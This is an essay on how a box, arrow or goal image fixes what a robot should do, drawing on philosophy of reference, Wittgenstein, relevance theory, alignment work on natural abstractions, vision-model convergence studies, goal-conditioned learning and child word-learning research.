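Appealing to natural kinds handles Goodman's cases better than appealing to causal contact does. Green is more natural than grue, and the ordinary goal of bringing the boxed object is more natural than its date-dependent rival g\*. The appeal helps less with the echidna, because echidnas and mammals are both natural kinds. It may even favour the wrong reading of the red box, "solid object" rather than "mug", because defining "mug" in terms of physics would take a very long definition and "solid object" a much shorter one.

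Putnam had already objected to constraints of this sort. Devitt (1997), in *On Determining Reference*, illustrates the objection with his cat, Nana. "Nana is a cat" is equally true if "Nana" refers to Fido, the dog next door, and "cat" refers to dogs. Like Quine with his proxy functions, Putnam argued that even a perfect scientific theory would be true under many such interpretations. If we say that "cat" is causally connected to cats, he answers that "causal" is another word that needs interpreting, so we have only added more theory. One could give the same reply to an appeal to "natural" kinds.

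Lewis and Devitt both answer that reference is fixed by causation itself, not by the sentence in which we mention it. Light from the mug reached the camera and produced those pixels, and would have done so even if nobody had a word for light. That seems correct, but Devitt later decided that it wasn't enough. One can define another relation, reference\*, which links "cat" to dogs through some other causal route, so we need to say why reference matters and reference\* doesn't. His answer is that reference explains what people do. Suppose a woman near Nana thinks "I love that cat" and strokes her. We can explain the stroking partly by the fact that her thought is about Nana, but an interpretation that links the thought to dogs explains nothing.

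Similarly, the user believes that drawing the box will get her the mug, draws it, and drinks from what the robot brings. Her behavior would make no sense if the box meant the stapler. But it makes about equal sense whether the box meant "that mug" or "any mug", and Devitt himself doubts that causal theories can solve the qua problem on their own.

### Pointers and natural abstractions

*The Pointers Problem*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes a related problem. He imagines an AI that learns what someone wants by showing them snapshots of possible worlds to rank. A genocide is taking place in one world, but the snapshots don't show it, so the person ranks that world about as high as a peaceful one. If news pictures of mass graves do turn up and the person ranks them low, the AI may conclude that the person wants genocides kept out of the news.

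The difficulty is that people care about *latent variables*, things in their own model of the world that they infer and don't observe directly. Trees are latent variables in this sense, and so is the happiness of strangers. If z stands for these variables and u(z) for how good the outcome is, then a person's choices depend only on

E[ u(z) | what the person has seen ],

their estimate of u(z). What they want is for u(z) itself to be high. The pointers problem is to say what in the world, or in an AI's model of it, corresponds to z. Sometimes nothing does. Wentworth's example is someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts.

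His *natural abstraction hypothesis* is a reason for optimism about the other cases. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into three claims: that most physical systems have a short summary containing everything relevant to things far away, that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones. Balls bouncing round a box illustrate the first claim. Tiny uncertainties about their positions grow until we can't predict where any ball is, but the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, so those are what an outsider can usefully know. Similarly, a mug consists of an enormous number of atoms, but what matters to someone across the room is mainly where the mug is, which way up it is and whether there is coffee in it.

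If the hypothesis is true, a network that has learned from enough photographs already has something close to the user's concept of a mug, and the box only has to select it. This resembles Lewis's view, but it is a claim about what learners do rather than what words mean. A reader's comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguishes the hypothesis that these abstractions are useful from the stronger one that they are unique. "Echidna", "monotreme" and "mammal" are all useful summaries of the same animal, so a version of the qua problem remains. Even if every learner has all three concepts, a box round the animal doesn't determine which one the user means.

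*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* suggests that agreement between learners may reflect what the learners have in common more than the structure of the world. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to swim fast, but the shape also depends on having a spine, and squid evolved a quite different one. Image classifiers and people likewise agree about ordinary photographs of apples, yet a barely visible change to the pixels can make a classifier confidently report a toaster. When researchers trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same image, the changes needed to fool them started to make sense to people. For example, a cloud altered to be classified as a mountain gained a dark outline, and its white became snow. On this account, a system can learn the human-like concept only if it has the right constraint. A robot that searches for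 whatever its network rates as most mug-like could run into such mismatches with human concepts even if nobody is trying to fool it.

### Do models learn the same visual concepts?

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) provide the best direct evidence in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of everyday objects. For each model, they computed a table S of how similar its internal codes are for every pair of photographs. They then approximated S as WWᵀ, where W is a table of non-negative scores with 50 columns. Each column is a dimension along which the photographs vary. Some dimensions have high scores for food or animals, others for a colour or a texture. Finally, they paired the dimensions of different models and measured how well each one matched its counterparts, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means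 a perfect match in every model.

The most widely shared dimension scored 0.54, against a ceiling of about 0.84 for repeated runs of the analysis on a single model. People who looked at the photographs that scored highest on each dimension found a common object or concept in 80% of the most shared dimensions, but could not interpret 78% of the least shared ones. The shared dimensions were also better at predicting which of three objects a person would call the odd one out. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise finds concepts that different vision architectures have in common.

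This supports the idea that a network will have "mug" available as a concept. But Mahner and colleagues call the convergence "far from complete", and the dimensions found in only one model contribute as much to its similarity table as the shared ones. These model-specific dimensions presumably count just as much when a robot judges success by a network's similarity score for two images.

Marked images often come with words, so it also matters whether vision and language models organize things alike. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they increasingly do, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their measure takes each item i, finds its k nearest neighbours in model A and in model B, and averages the overlap:

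|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured how far a vision model and a language model agree on an item's ten nearest neighbours. The overlap was 0.135 on 1,024 captioned images and fell to 0.008 on 15 million, while pairs of models of the same type stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, and the language model's a caption about the same make of car. Both models have the category "car", but they differ on which other cars are most similar to this one. A user who draws a box around a car and types "another like this" has likewise not specified which similarity matters, such as pose or make.

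Part of the apparent convergence was also a statistical artefact. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks score as more alike even when they are unrelated. Wide layers raise the similarity expected by chance, and deep networks have more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. When the researchers estimated the chance level by shuffling the pairing of images and captions, and corrected for it, the trend towards overall similarity largely disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours survived. Koepke and colleagues object that comparing ten nearest neighbours out of a thousand items is still coarse. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly agree about which items are related, both locally and across the whole collection,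 but much less about the distances between them. Two models might therefore agree on the best candidates for "mug" but disagree about how different from a mug an object must be before the robot should leave it alone.

On current evidence, the convergence claim holds for broad categories of everyday objects but weakens as the distinctions get finer. Even if models agreed with each other, they might not agree with users. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that two networks could converge on a distinction that has no adequate human description.

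### Slots and bare patches

Many targets belong to kinds whose members share no underlying nature. Mugs are a difficult case because they can be clay, steel or plastic, but causal theorists can say that artefacts of one kind share a design and a function. A slot in an egg tray is harder to explain. It is a gap with cardboard around it, and it counts as a slot because an egg fits in it. If the user draws a box around it in the image and types "put the egg here", she doesn't have the cardboard or the air in mind.

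Suppose she boxes a bare patch of table because she wants her laptop there. The underlying nature of the sample is laminate, and the whole table top is laminate, so the robot could put the laptop anywhere on the table. A causal theorist would do better to treat the box as naming an individual place, much as "Paris" names a city. But the same pixels show both a region of the table and a region of the room, which no longer coincide once someone pushes the table half a metre. Yu and colleagues' robot faced the same ambiguity whenever its egg tray moved. Causal contact can't determine which region the box names, because the same light came from both.

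Naturalness doesn't help much either, as the patch is no more natural than an overlapping one two centimetres to the left. Natural abstraction at least distinguishes the slot from the patch. The width and position of a slot affect whether an egg stays put, so a good summary of the tray would include them. The edges of the patch affect nothing until somebody plans to use it, and they depend on the size of the laptop, which isn't in the photograph. Mahner and colleagues used photographs of named objects, so their results don't show whether vision models would agree about where such a patch begins and ends.

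## The view that shared purpose and convention fix the goal

On the view that shared purpose and convention fix the goal, what two people are doing together determines which reading is correct. A colleague who had just watched the user take her laptop out of its bag would put the laptop on the bare patch of table she had boxed, with the keyboard towards her chair, and wouldn't care exactly where the patch's edges were. The view comes mainly from Wittgenstein, who began by admitting how little pointing achieves by itself.

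### Pencils, nuts and chessmen

In the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students in the 1930s, Wittgenstein explains the made-up word "tove" by pointing to a pencil and saying "this is tove". A listener could take "tove" to mean "pencil", "round", "wood", "hard" or "one". In a similar example in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), someone points to two nuts and says "That is called 'two'". The listener may think that "two" names this group of nuts. If the speaker had wanted to name the group, the listener might have taken the name for a number. Wittgenstein concludes that pointing "can be variously interpreted in every case".

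Concentrating on the right feature doesn't settle which feature a teacher is pointing to. If he points to a round object, says "circle", runs his eyes along the outline and has a certain feeling, a pupil who sees the eye movements and shares the feeling can still use the word differently afterwards. Whether the teacher pointed to the shape or to the colour depends on what happened before and after he pointed.

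Wittgenstein sounds like Quine so far, but he also calls the definition of "two" by pointing to two nuts "perfectly exact". It works if the listener already knows what kind of use the new word will have. Someone who knows how to use colour words will understand "That is called 'sepia'" straight away. Someone who knows chess but hasn't seen a king of that shape before can learn how to use the piece from "This is the king". They needn't be able to state the rules, since people can learn board games by watching, but they need to know what a piece in a game is.

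He also imagines a builder whose assistant understands only a few orders. The builder says "d, slab, there", shows a colour sample and points to a place on the site. The assistant carries four slabs of that colour to the place, one for each letter up to d. The assistant ignores the sample's shape because samples are used to show colours in this language. A red box could work the same way. In a café kitchen where people box whatever needs washing, a box round a mug could mean any mug like it. In a lost-property office it would mean that individual mug, and for a removal firm it might mean the spot where the sofa should go.

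Wittgenstein accepts that pointing can always be misunderstood, but he isn't a sceptic about it, because he thinks an explanation only has to prevent the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur. Saying "this *number* is called 'two'" while pointing at two nuts helps a listener who would otherwise take "two" as a name for the nuts. Whether the word "number" is necessary depends on the listener and the circumstances. Quine and Kripke's sceptic ask for an explanation that excludes every rival reading, but Wittgenstein doesn't think ordinary explanations need to do that. We can tell how someone took a definition from how they use the word afterwards. *Wittgenstein on naming and ostensive definition* (Speaks, 2007) draws the wider lesson that naming can't be the foundation of language, because it already depends on custom and training.

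Even a well-established practice has gaps. In another version of the builder's language, each tool has a mark on it, and the assistant brings whichever tool bears the mark that the builder shows him. Suppose a tool breaks and the builder, not knowing this, shows its mark. Wittgenstein says that nothing has been settled about this case. The assistant might stand there at a loss or bring the pieces, or the two could agree that he should shake his head. The mug whose handle comes off on the way is a similar case. As on Quine's view, there may be no answer for the robot to discover, but the people involved can decide on one and keep to it.

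### What would be worth pointing out

None of this explains how a listener works out what somebody is trying to convey when the activity leaves several possibilities. Relevance theory, a theory of communication from linguistics and cognitive science, offers an account. Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, give the example of a guest who would like another drink. She could quietly leave her empty glass where the host will see it. She would then be influencing what he thinks, but without letting him know that she was trying to. If she waves the glass at him, she has two intentions:

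- an *informative intention*, to inform him that she would like a drink;
- a *communicative intention*, to make him aware of that informative intention.

Because she waves the glass openly, a host who sees her can normally conclude that she would like a drink. Just noticing the glass would only justify concluding that she might.

The explanation depends on a technical notion of relevance. Something is more relevant to a person if they can draw more worthwhile conclusions from it, and less relevant if drawing them takes more effort. Suppose Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, phones her host to ask about dinner. "We are serving chicken" is more relevant to her than "We are serving meat", because she can conclude more from it. It is also more relevant than "Either we are serving chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46", which has the same consequences but requires her to do a sum.

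Anyone who openly asks for attention gives the audience reason to expect that paying attention will be worth the effort. According to Wilson and Sperber, the audience can also presume that the signal is the most relevant one the communicator was able and willing to produce. A sensible audience therefore considers interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first one that is relevant enough. A communicator who wants to be understood will try to make that interpretation the intended one.

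This procedure quickly eliminates some of the eight readings of the red box. "Whatever stands in a red box" would hardly occur to anyone, and a printed photograph held under the lens is no use to someone who wants coffee. Choosing between "that individual mug" and "any mug" is harder. If the user could have typed "fetch a mug" but drew a box instead, the box suggests that she cares which mug she gets. But if the software requires a box with every order, the box is no evidence that she does. So a robot that reasoned like this would need information about what its interface allows users to do.

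Sometimes even a perfect audience couldn't extract an exact goal from pointing. Sperber and Wilson (2015), in *Beyond Speaker's Meaning*, compare pointing to a clock with pointing to dark clouds during a walk. If somebody has asked the time, pointing to the clock conveys something as precise as "It's five o'clock". Pointing to the clouds conveys roughly that it may rain and that the walkers might want to reconsider their plans. Circling a messy desk in a photo and typing "sort this out" is more like pointing to the clouds.

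They also discuss somebody who says "To open a champagne bottle, you can do this" and then opens one. She may be left-handed, and she exaggerates some movements to make them easier to see. The audience has to work out which features to copy, and knowing that she is demonstrating something helps them do so. A robot that learns from relabelled recordings often lacks this help, because nobody chose the last frame to communicate anything. If the frame happens to show a towel on the floor, there is no point in asking why someone wanted to show it.

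### Intention or what an audience would infer

When a user marks the wrong thing, what she intends differs from what her audience can best infer. Philosophers have studied such cases involving *demonstratives*, words like "that" and "she" used to talk about something in the surroundings.

King, in *The Metasemantics of Contextual Sensitivity*, argues that neither a gesture nor an intention is enough by itself. However carefully he points at his friend Dan, he also points at Dan's shirt and jacket. But suppose he stands on a pier with thousands of people in view, waves vaguely to the north and says "She looks like a strong swimmer", with one particular competitor in mind. Nobody could tell which woman he means, and he thinks it implausible that his words refer to her merely because he was thinking of her. On his *coordination account*, a demonstrative refers to an object if two conditions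 hold:

1. the speaker intends it to refer to that object;
2. a competent, attentive and reasonable hearer who knew what the participants take for granted would know that the speaker intends this.

The actual hearer may be half asleep, as long as an attentive one would have understood.

The philosopher David Kaplan devised an example in which the conditions conflict. A man points behind him, without checking, to the place where a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has long hung, and says that it shows a great philosopher. He doesn't know that someone has replaced it with a picture of the politician Spiro Agnew. The same conflict can arise with a marked image. Suppose a user draws a box around the mug beside the sink without looking closely, because she is sure it's hers, but it belongs to a colleague. The robot should bring her own mug, wherever it is, if her intention fixes the goal,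 but the colleague's mug if the goal is whatever a competent audience would infer. King's account requires both conditions to be met, and no mug meets both, so on that account the box has no correct target.

*Parasitic intentions. A case against intentionalism* (2023) reports experiments in which ordinary speakers tended to judge statements like the one about the picture to be false. This suggests that they took it to be about Agnew's picture, despite what the speaker had in mind. Defenders of intention reply that the speaker also intended to talk about whatever picture he was pointing at, and that this second intention determines the reference. The paper objects that the second intention does so only because it relies on clues that the audience can use, such as the direction of the finger. The clues could then determine the reference without the intention.

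Stojnic, Stone and Lepore (2013), in *Deixis (Even Without Pointing)*, likewise give intention no role in fixing the referent, but they hold that linguistic rules fix it and that a pointing gesture is part of the grammar of the utterance. One of their examples, "Put that there", said while pointing first to an object and then to a place, could be an order to a robot. They criticize King with another mistaken speaker. He believes Ann is behind him, but Sue has just taken her place. He points behind him and says "She is smart". A listener who knows about the swap can work out that he meant Ann. In their view, though, he *said* that Sue is smart, and the listener has repaired his remark.

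The distinction between understanding an instruction and repairing it seems to hold for marked images too. If a household robot notices that the boxed mug belongs to someone else, bringing the user her own mug would often be helpful, but the robot would be correcting her instruction rather than following it. In a warehouse where one worker draws boxes on the images and another checks the results, the second worker must be able to tell what a box means without knowing what the first had in mind.

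### A grammar of arrows and circles

People can also agree explicitly on what marks mean. Li, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Visual Instruction*, designed a small drawn language for ordering robot arms about. The user draws on a picture of the scene with a stylus. An arrow is a sequence of points in the image,

Arrow = {p₀, p₁, …, pₙ},

where the tail p₀ shows where to grasp the object, the points along the shaft show the path, and the head pₙ shows where the movement should end. Colours give the order of the steps: green for the first, blue for the second and pink for the third. Numbers tell the two arms of a two-armed robot apart.

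The centre of a circle can mark a place to grip, a pivot to turn something around, or a place to press, as on a button. Sometimes the other marks show which is meant. A circle without an arrow means the robot should pick something up or select it, while a circle with an arrow means it should rotate something by the amount the arrow shows. But a circle on a button means "press" only to someone who knows what buttons are for, so the grammar relies on knowledge of objects that isn't in the drawing.

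The system divides the interpretation between two programs. A model that processes images and text receives the drawing, the original picture and a standard prompt. It describes the task, plans the steps and writes code with commands such as `move()` and `grasp()`. A separate detector, which Li and colleagues trained on 2,000 images, finds the tails, shafts and heads of the arrows. A depth camera then converts these points into positions in space. At each step, the arm tries to reduce

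L = α·δ_trans + (1 − α)·δ_rot,

where δ_trans is how far the gripper is from its target position and δ_rot is how far it is from its target angle. The value of α is 1 for pushing or carrying and 0 for turning. The difference between reading an arrow as "push this" and as "turn this" therefore comes down to a single number in the formula.

Li and colleagues tested the system on eight real and three simulated tasks, with ten trials of each. The objects and settings were new to it, and several scenes contained distracting objects. In the real-world trials, it succeeded 87.5% of the time with a fine-tuned version of the model LLaVA-13B and 82.5% with GPT-4o, which was not fine-tuned. Two systems that took instructions in words did much worse. CoPa averaged 45%. Li and colleagues report an average of 43.8% for VoxPoser, but the eight scores they list for it average 35%. Both systems failed every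 trial of a task that required the arm to follow a particular path, whereas the drawn instructions worked in 60% or 70% of trials. In simulation, the new system averaged about 77%. The robot model Octo scored 13.3% with a goal image and 3% with words, and another model, RT-1-X, scored 20% with words.

These are good results for the convention, but they don't show how much of the advantage comes from drawing. The new system also had a detector trained to find parts of arrows, while CoPa and VoxPoser used general-purpose detectors to locate objects. Octo and RT-1-X produce movements directly, without a written plan.

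### What the prompt and the examples add

The model always receives the drawing with the standard prompt, which asks a question about it, so the model doesn't have to work out that the green line is an instruction and not part of the scene. In the builder's language, the assistant's upbringing teaches that the builder's words are instructions.

For the fine-tuned model, Li and colleagues also made 15,000 training examples, each with a marked image from an existing collection of robot recordings, a simple question and an answer. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and the researchers filtered them using human feedback. They drew each task in three to eight versions with different paths, styles and line thicknesses, which gave the fine-tuned model evidence that these differences don't change what the robot should do.

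Training had an uneven effect. Human judges assessed whether the models had correctly described the real-world tasks and planned the steps, and the fine-tuned LLaVA scored 38%, against 81% for GPT-4o. On one task it never gave a correct description and plan, yet the robot using it succeeded in all ten trials. Li and colleagues explain that the model's code could be right even when it had misidentified something in the scene. The positions came from the detector, so the arm could still go to the right place. If what someone does with a sign shows how they understand it, then the robot as a whole understood the arrow. But its success is equally compatible with taking the arrow to indicate only places in the picture, and not the object there.

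Words can help a user check which reading a system has adopted. *ImageInThat* (Mahadevan, Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) describes an editor that lets people instruct a kitchen robot by dragging objects around in a picture. A user who wants an orange inside a bowl can only drag it on top of the bowl, because the editor doesn't simulate physics. The software therefore adds a caption such as "Move the orange from the counter into the bowl", which the user can change. Ten people who tried it needed 64.8% less time than with written instructions alone. Like the word "number" in "this number is called 'two'", the caption settles a question that the picture leaves open.

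### Who teaches the convention?

The main objection to this view is that people have to teach conventions too, and can only do so with words, which need explaining, or examples, which can be misread. In the drawn language, for example, green has the colour values (0, 255, 94) and blue has (0, 255, 247). A stroke with the values (0, 255, 170) might belong to the first step or the second, because the examples fit many different dividing lines between the two colours. A learner could also misunderstand an added rule that a last value above 170 counts as blue. Conventions also vary between systems. SAM 3, an image-segmentation model from Meta, can treat a box round one object as a request for every object of that kind, whereas earlier versions treated it as a request for only that object.

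Wittgenstein replies that people do something like interpreting before they obey some orders, but not before others. Someone told to "fetch me a red flower from that meadow" could carry a chart that pairs colour words with coloured squares, and compare each flower with the square next to "red". Usually, though, people just look around, walk up to a flower and pick it. Wittgenstein uses the order "imagine a red patch" to argue that they needn't compare the flower with a mental picture of red either, since nobody would think that you have to imagine a red patch beforehand as a pattern for the one you're about to imagine.

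This reply stops the regress, because a learner who simply responds to the sign doesn't need another sign to explain it. It also changes what we should expect of teaching, since Wittgenstein says that children first learn to talk through training rather than explanation. In another text, published by the Ludwig Wittgenstein Project, he compares this closely to training an animal with examples, rewards and punishments. He adds in the *Investigations* that the same pointing would have produced a quite different understanding with different training.

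But a trained response can be wrong. A dog that has learned to fetch slippers when its owner points to the door responds without interpreting anything, but the owner may have wanted it to go outside. Kripke's sceptic would add that the training fits more than one rule. We can call the response a mistake only if there is a practice in which people respond in much the same way and correct those who don't. So the reply applies to a robot only if the robot is, in some sense, part of such a practice.

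### Whether a model shares the practice

If use is the test, what matters is whether a neural network treats new marks as people would, even if it has never had a childhood or worked on a building site. Models that learn from human pictures and text have seen plenty of arrows on maps and rings round mistakes in homework, often with text explaining what they were for. Li and colleagues provide some evidence that this exposure helps. Three large models from 2024, which they had not trained on the drawn language, correctly described and planned the real-world tasks in 81% (GPT-4o), 70% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 68% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) of cases. Four smaller models scored zero. The large models can't have picked up everything from human practice, since few people would guess that pink comes after blue, but they evidently had something that made the language easy to learn.

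The same experiments also suggest that the models didn't share a single practice, with people or with each other. On one task GPT-4o and Gemini always succeeded and Claude always failed, while on another GPT-4o and Claude always succeeded and Gemini succeeded 10% of the time. The researchers also compared hand-drawn marks with neat geometric ones. Neat marks raised GPT-4o's score from 57% to 97%, but lowered Gemini's from 70% to 53% and Claude's from 97% to 90%. People who can read a scribbled arrow can normally read a neat one, so these differences seem odd for models that all learned what arrows mean from people. More recent models are far more capable and may well agree more, but higher scores on familiar kinds of task wouldn't establish whether they would extend a convention to a new case as people do.

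A collection of pictures and captions also leaves out much of what happens between the builder and his assistant. It may show that someone drew a ring round a slab, but not that the assistant brought the wrong one or what the builder said to him. Training with human feedback supplies some of this. It is more like teaching the builder's children by example, reward and punishment than like giving them an explanation, and it could give a robot responses that people would accept without either side having to interpret anything.

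Even then, the part of a robot that has learned from human practice may not control the arm. In the system built by Li and colleagues, the language model was trained on a great deal of human drawing and writing, but the detector has learned only to find the parts of arrows and circles. Suppose the user draws an arrow from a lemon to a bowl, and somebody moves the lemon before the arm starts. The written plan may read "pick up the lemon", but the coordinates come from the drawing, so the arm would presumably reach for the empty spot, whereas a human assistant would pick up the lemon from its new place.

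## The view that the learner's training fixes the goal

On this view, a system's training determines what goal an image specifies. A trained system turns every image into an internal code, and its goal is whatever that code preserves from the image. If two images get the same code, the system can't treat them as different goals. For example, a robot arm whose detector learned to find where arrows begin and end may reach for the spot where a lemon used to be. On this view, the arrow specified that spot for the robot, even though the lemon is no longer there.

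### A goal image as a class of states

When a system tests for success by comparing two lists of numbers, the usual rule, as Colas and colleagues give it, counts a state s as a success if

D(φ(s), φ(g)) < ε,

where φ(s) and φ(g) are the lists, or features, for the state and the goal image g, D measures the distance between them, and ε is the tolerance. A goal image therefore fixes only a class of states:

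G(g) = { s : D(φ(s), φ(g)) < ε }.

As the tolerance shrinks towards zero, the class shrinks to the states that φ maps to the same point as g. If φ gives the same numbers for a yellow mug and a blue one, no photograph can specify to this system that the mug should be yellow rather than blue.

Features that φ does preserve can still count for more or less. Suppose φ records the position p of a mug along a shelf, in steps of 10 cm, and its colour c, which is 0 for yellow and 1 for blue. The goal image shows a yellow mug at position 0. The robot can bring about state A, with the yellow mug 20 cm too far along, or state B, with a blue mug in exactly the right place. Let the squared distance to the goal be

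D² = w_p · p² + w_c · c²,

where w_p and w_c are the weights of position and colour.

| Weights | A: yellow mug, 20 cm off | B: blue mug, in place | Nearer to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| w_p = 1, w_c = 1 | 4 | 1 | B |
| w_p = ¼, w_c = 4 | 1 | 4 | A |

If the system accepts any squared distance below 2, it accepts only the blue mug under the top row and only the yellow mug under the bottom row, even though the photograph is the same.

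Nobody has to choose such weights on purpose. With both weights at 1, state A would be at a squared distance of 400 if the position were recorded in centimetres and 0.04 if it were recorded in metres, while state B would be at 1 in either case. Training a neural network sets a vast number of weights like these, which the user never sees.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a real robot arm that plans in this way. Its encoder turns a camera image into a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell. A second network, trained on about 62 hours of robot recordings, predicts how those numbers would change after a series of movements. The robot searches for the series a₁…a_T that minimizes

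‖ P(a₁…a_T; s, z) − z_g ‖₁,

the total difference between the predicted code and the code z_g of the goal image, given the arm's present pose s and the code z of what the camera sees now. It makes the first movement, looks again and repeats the search. With a single goal image, the arm moved its gripper to within 4 cm of the place shown. To have it pick something up and put it elsewhere, the researchers also supplied two intermediate images, one with the object in the gripper and one with the object near its destination.

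A planner that works from a final image alone can go wrong because of how much weight it gives to each part of the scene. In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) measured these weights in a similar planner on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They moved the arm and the object independently and recorded how far each change moved the code. In all nine tasks that involved an object, the penalty for shifting only the hand by 5 cm was between 2.6 and 14 times as large as the penalty for leaving only the object off target. They then ran the planner on six of these tasks, with a perfect simulator to predict the results of its movements, and it solved none of the 72 episodes.

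The code did contain the object's position, since a simple linear readout of the same features located the object to within the margin that the tasks allowed. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports the same mismatch for an agent moving between two rooms. Distances between positions decoded from the agent's code correlated with the true distances at 0.99, but distances between the raw codes correlated at only 0.48. So the target depends on how the system uses its code as well as on what the code preserves.

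Sakib and colleagues also found a remedy. They kept the planner and its weights, but replaced the final goal image with the frame 20 steps ahead in a recording of the same task. The planner then solved 65 of the 72 episodes. According to them, copying the recorded arm from one frame to the next moves the object along as it moved in the recording. The system's measure of distance still depended mostly on the arm, so the 90% success rate alone would wrongly suggest that the system's goal was to move the object.

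### What a goal code should keep

*Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) sets two requirements for a representation of a goal. It must keep enough information for an agent to act optimally, and it must discard everything that makes no difference to reaching the goal, such as background noise.

They propose describing a goal by how many steps it takes to get there from every other state:

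φ(g) = [ d(s₁, g), d(s₂, g), …, d(s_K, g) ].

For three rooms in a row, with one step between neighbours, the code for the left room is [0, 1, 2], for the middle room [1, 0, 1] and for the right room [2, 1, 0]. An agent can act on this code alone by checking which of its possible next states has the smallest distance in the list and going there. If its actions have uncertain results, it instead maximizes the average of γ^d, where γ is a number just below 1 that makes later success worth less. Repainting the right room changes no distances, so it doesn't change the code.

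The proof that the code ignores noise depends on what counts as noise. Park and colleagues assume that every observation comes from exactly one underlying state, and that the agent succeeds when its underlying state matches that of the goal image. For a robot, they take the underlying state to be the true poses of the arm and the objects. Lighting then counts as noise, but the arm's pose becomes part of the goal, as it does when relabelling with full states. If the user's mug and an identical one produce exactly the same photograph, they can't belong to different states under this assumption, so the goal "that individual mug" can't be stated. The designer therefore has to decide which differences count before the proof applies.

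In practice, Park and colleagues estimate the distances from recorded behaviour. On 13 simulated tasks in which the agent received numerical states, their goal code raised average success from 34% to 41% with one standard learning algorithm. On seven tasks with camera images, it did best or tied for best on five. On the other two, puzzles in which pressing a button also changes the colour of its neighbours, all five methods of learning a goal code scored 0%, while a policy that received the raw goal image scored 22% and 65%. This is probably because the five methods processed the goal image separately from the current one. When the researchers made the raw-image policy do the same, it also scored 0%.

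Training a code to predict only how far away the goal is can merge goals that need different actions. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, illustrate this with an agent on the number line that can step left or right. At position 5, the goals 4 and 6 are both one step away. A code that keeps only |s − g| gives 1 for both, which predicts the remaining time perfectly and leaves the agent unable to choose a direction. They call a code Z *action-sufficient* if

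I(A; G | S, Z) = 0,

meaning that once we know the state S and the code, the full goal G tells us nothing more about the best action A. The code of Park and colleagues passes this particular test, since it lists distances from every position and the lists for 4 and 6 differ. But many systems do learn their goal codes by predicting distance or value. On simulated tasks with cubes, Hyeon and colleagues got much higher success from a code trained together with the policy, even though the other code's predictions reliably improved as the agent neared the goal.

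The accuracy of the distances may matter less than Park and colleagues' theory suggests. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) computed the exact distances in simulated mazes and gave them to the agent in place of the learned estimates. Average success over five tasks was 48% with the exact distances and 51% with the learned estimates. Success changed little even when they added enough fixed noise to reverse the order of distant goals. This is plausibly because each place still had its own code, and a policy network can learn what to do for an arbitrary label. A policy that simply receives the code as an input is affected mostly by which goals share a code. The weights matter more for a planner that tries to make a distance small.

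In these mazes, the agent received coordinates. When an agent has to find its goal by sight, training can tie the goal to one appearance. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) changed only the appearance of the object that agents had learned to find in simulated houses. One agent's success rate fell from 94% to 58%, while the rates of agents with pretrained encoders fell much less.

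### Which features children keep

Children have to make the same choice when someone points at a thing and names it, and psychologists have studied which features they use. In the standard experiment, which goes back to Landau and colleagues, a researcher shows a child a made-up object, gives it a made-up name, and asks which other objects have that name. One has exactly the same shape as the original, while others share its colour or texture. By about age two, children typically choose the one with the same shape. Psychologists call this the *shape bias*.

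The wording of the request matters. *Seeing the Forest but Naming the Trees* notes that young children don't show the same bias if the researcher leaves out the name and asks them to find one that matches. In its own experiments, adults took an unfamiliar noun to name an object rather than a place. If people carry these habits over to marked images, a box captioned "this is a dax" would suggest other things of that shape, while one captioned "like this" might not.

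Children also seem to assume that a new word names a whole object and not a part of it. *Mutual exclusivity*, the assumption that each object has only one name, can override this. *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity* describes the classic experiments by Markman and Wachtel (1988), who asked three-year-olds to "show me the x", where x was a nonsense syllable. When the object in front of them was unfamiliar, the children took the word to be its name. When the only object there was one they could already name, they tended to take the word to mean a part or attribute of it. So a child who already knows "mug" might well take a new word to mean the handle.

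Psychologists disagree about where these biases come from. Some think children bring such constraints to word learning. Others think children learn the shape bias from their first words, since most early nouns name categories of solid things that share a shape, such as balls and spoons. *Beyond modeling abstractions* cites two findings that support the second view. Children's attention to shape grew with the number of nouns they knew, and 17-month-olds trained intensively on shape-based categories developed the bias early and then learned words faster outside the laboratory.

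Training can also produce a different bias. Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the Shape of Things*, spent seven weeks teaching twelve 17-month-olds names for objects while demonstrating what the objects were for. Twelve others saw the same objects without names or demonstrations. Only the trained infants later extended new names by function, as adults usually do. The groups were small, and the experiment doesn't show whether the demonstrations would have worked without the names.

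This is good evidence that experience can determine which feature a child prefers. But children could still start with some preferences, and since the training concerned shape and function, the assumption about whole objects could be innate. *The Role of Saliency in Learning First Words* reports signs of mutual exclusivity at ten months, when children know very few words, although researchers dispute whether those infants were reasoning about names or just drawn to the newer object.

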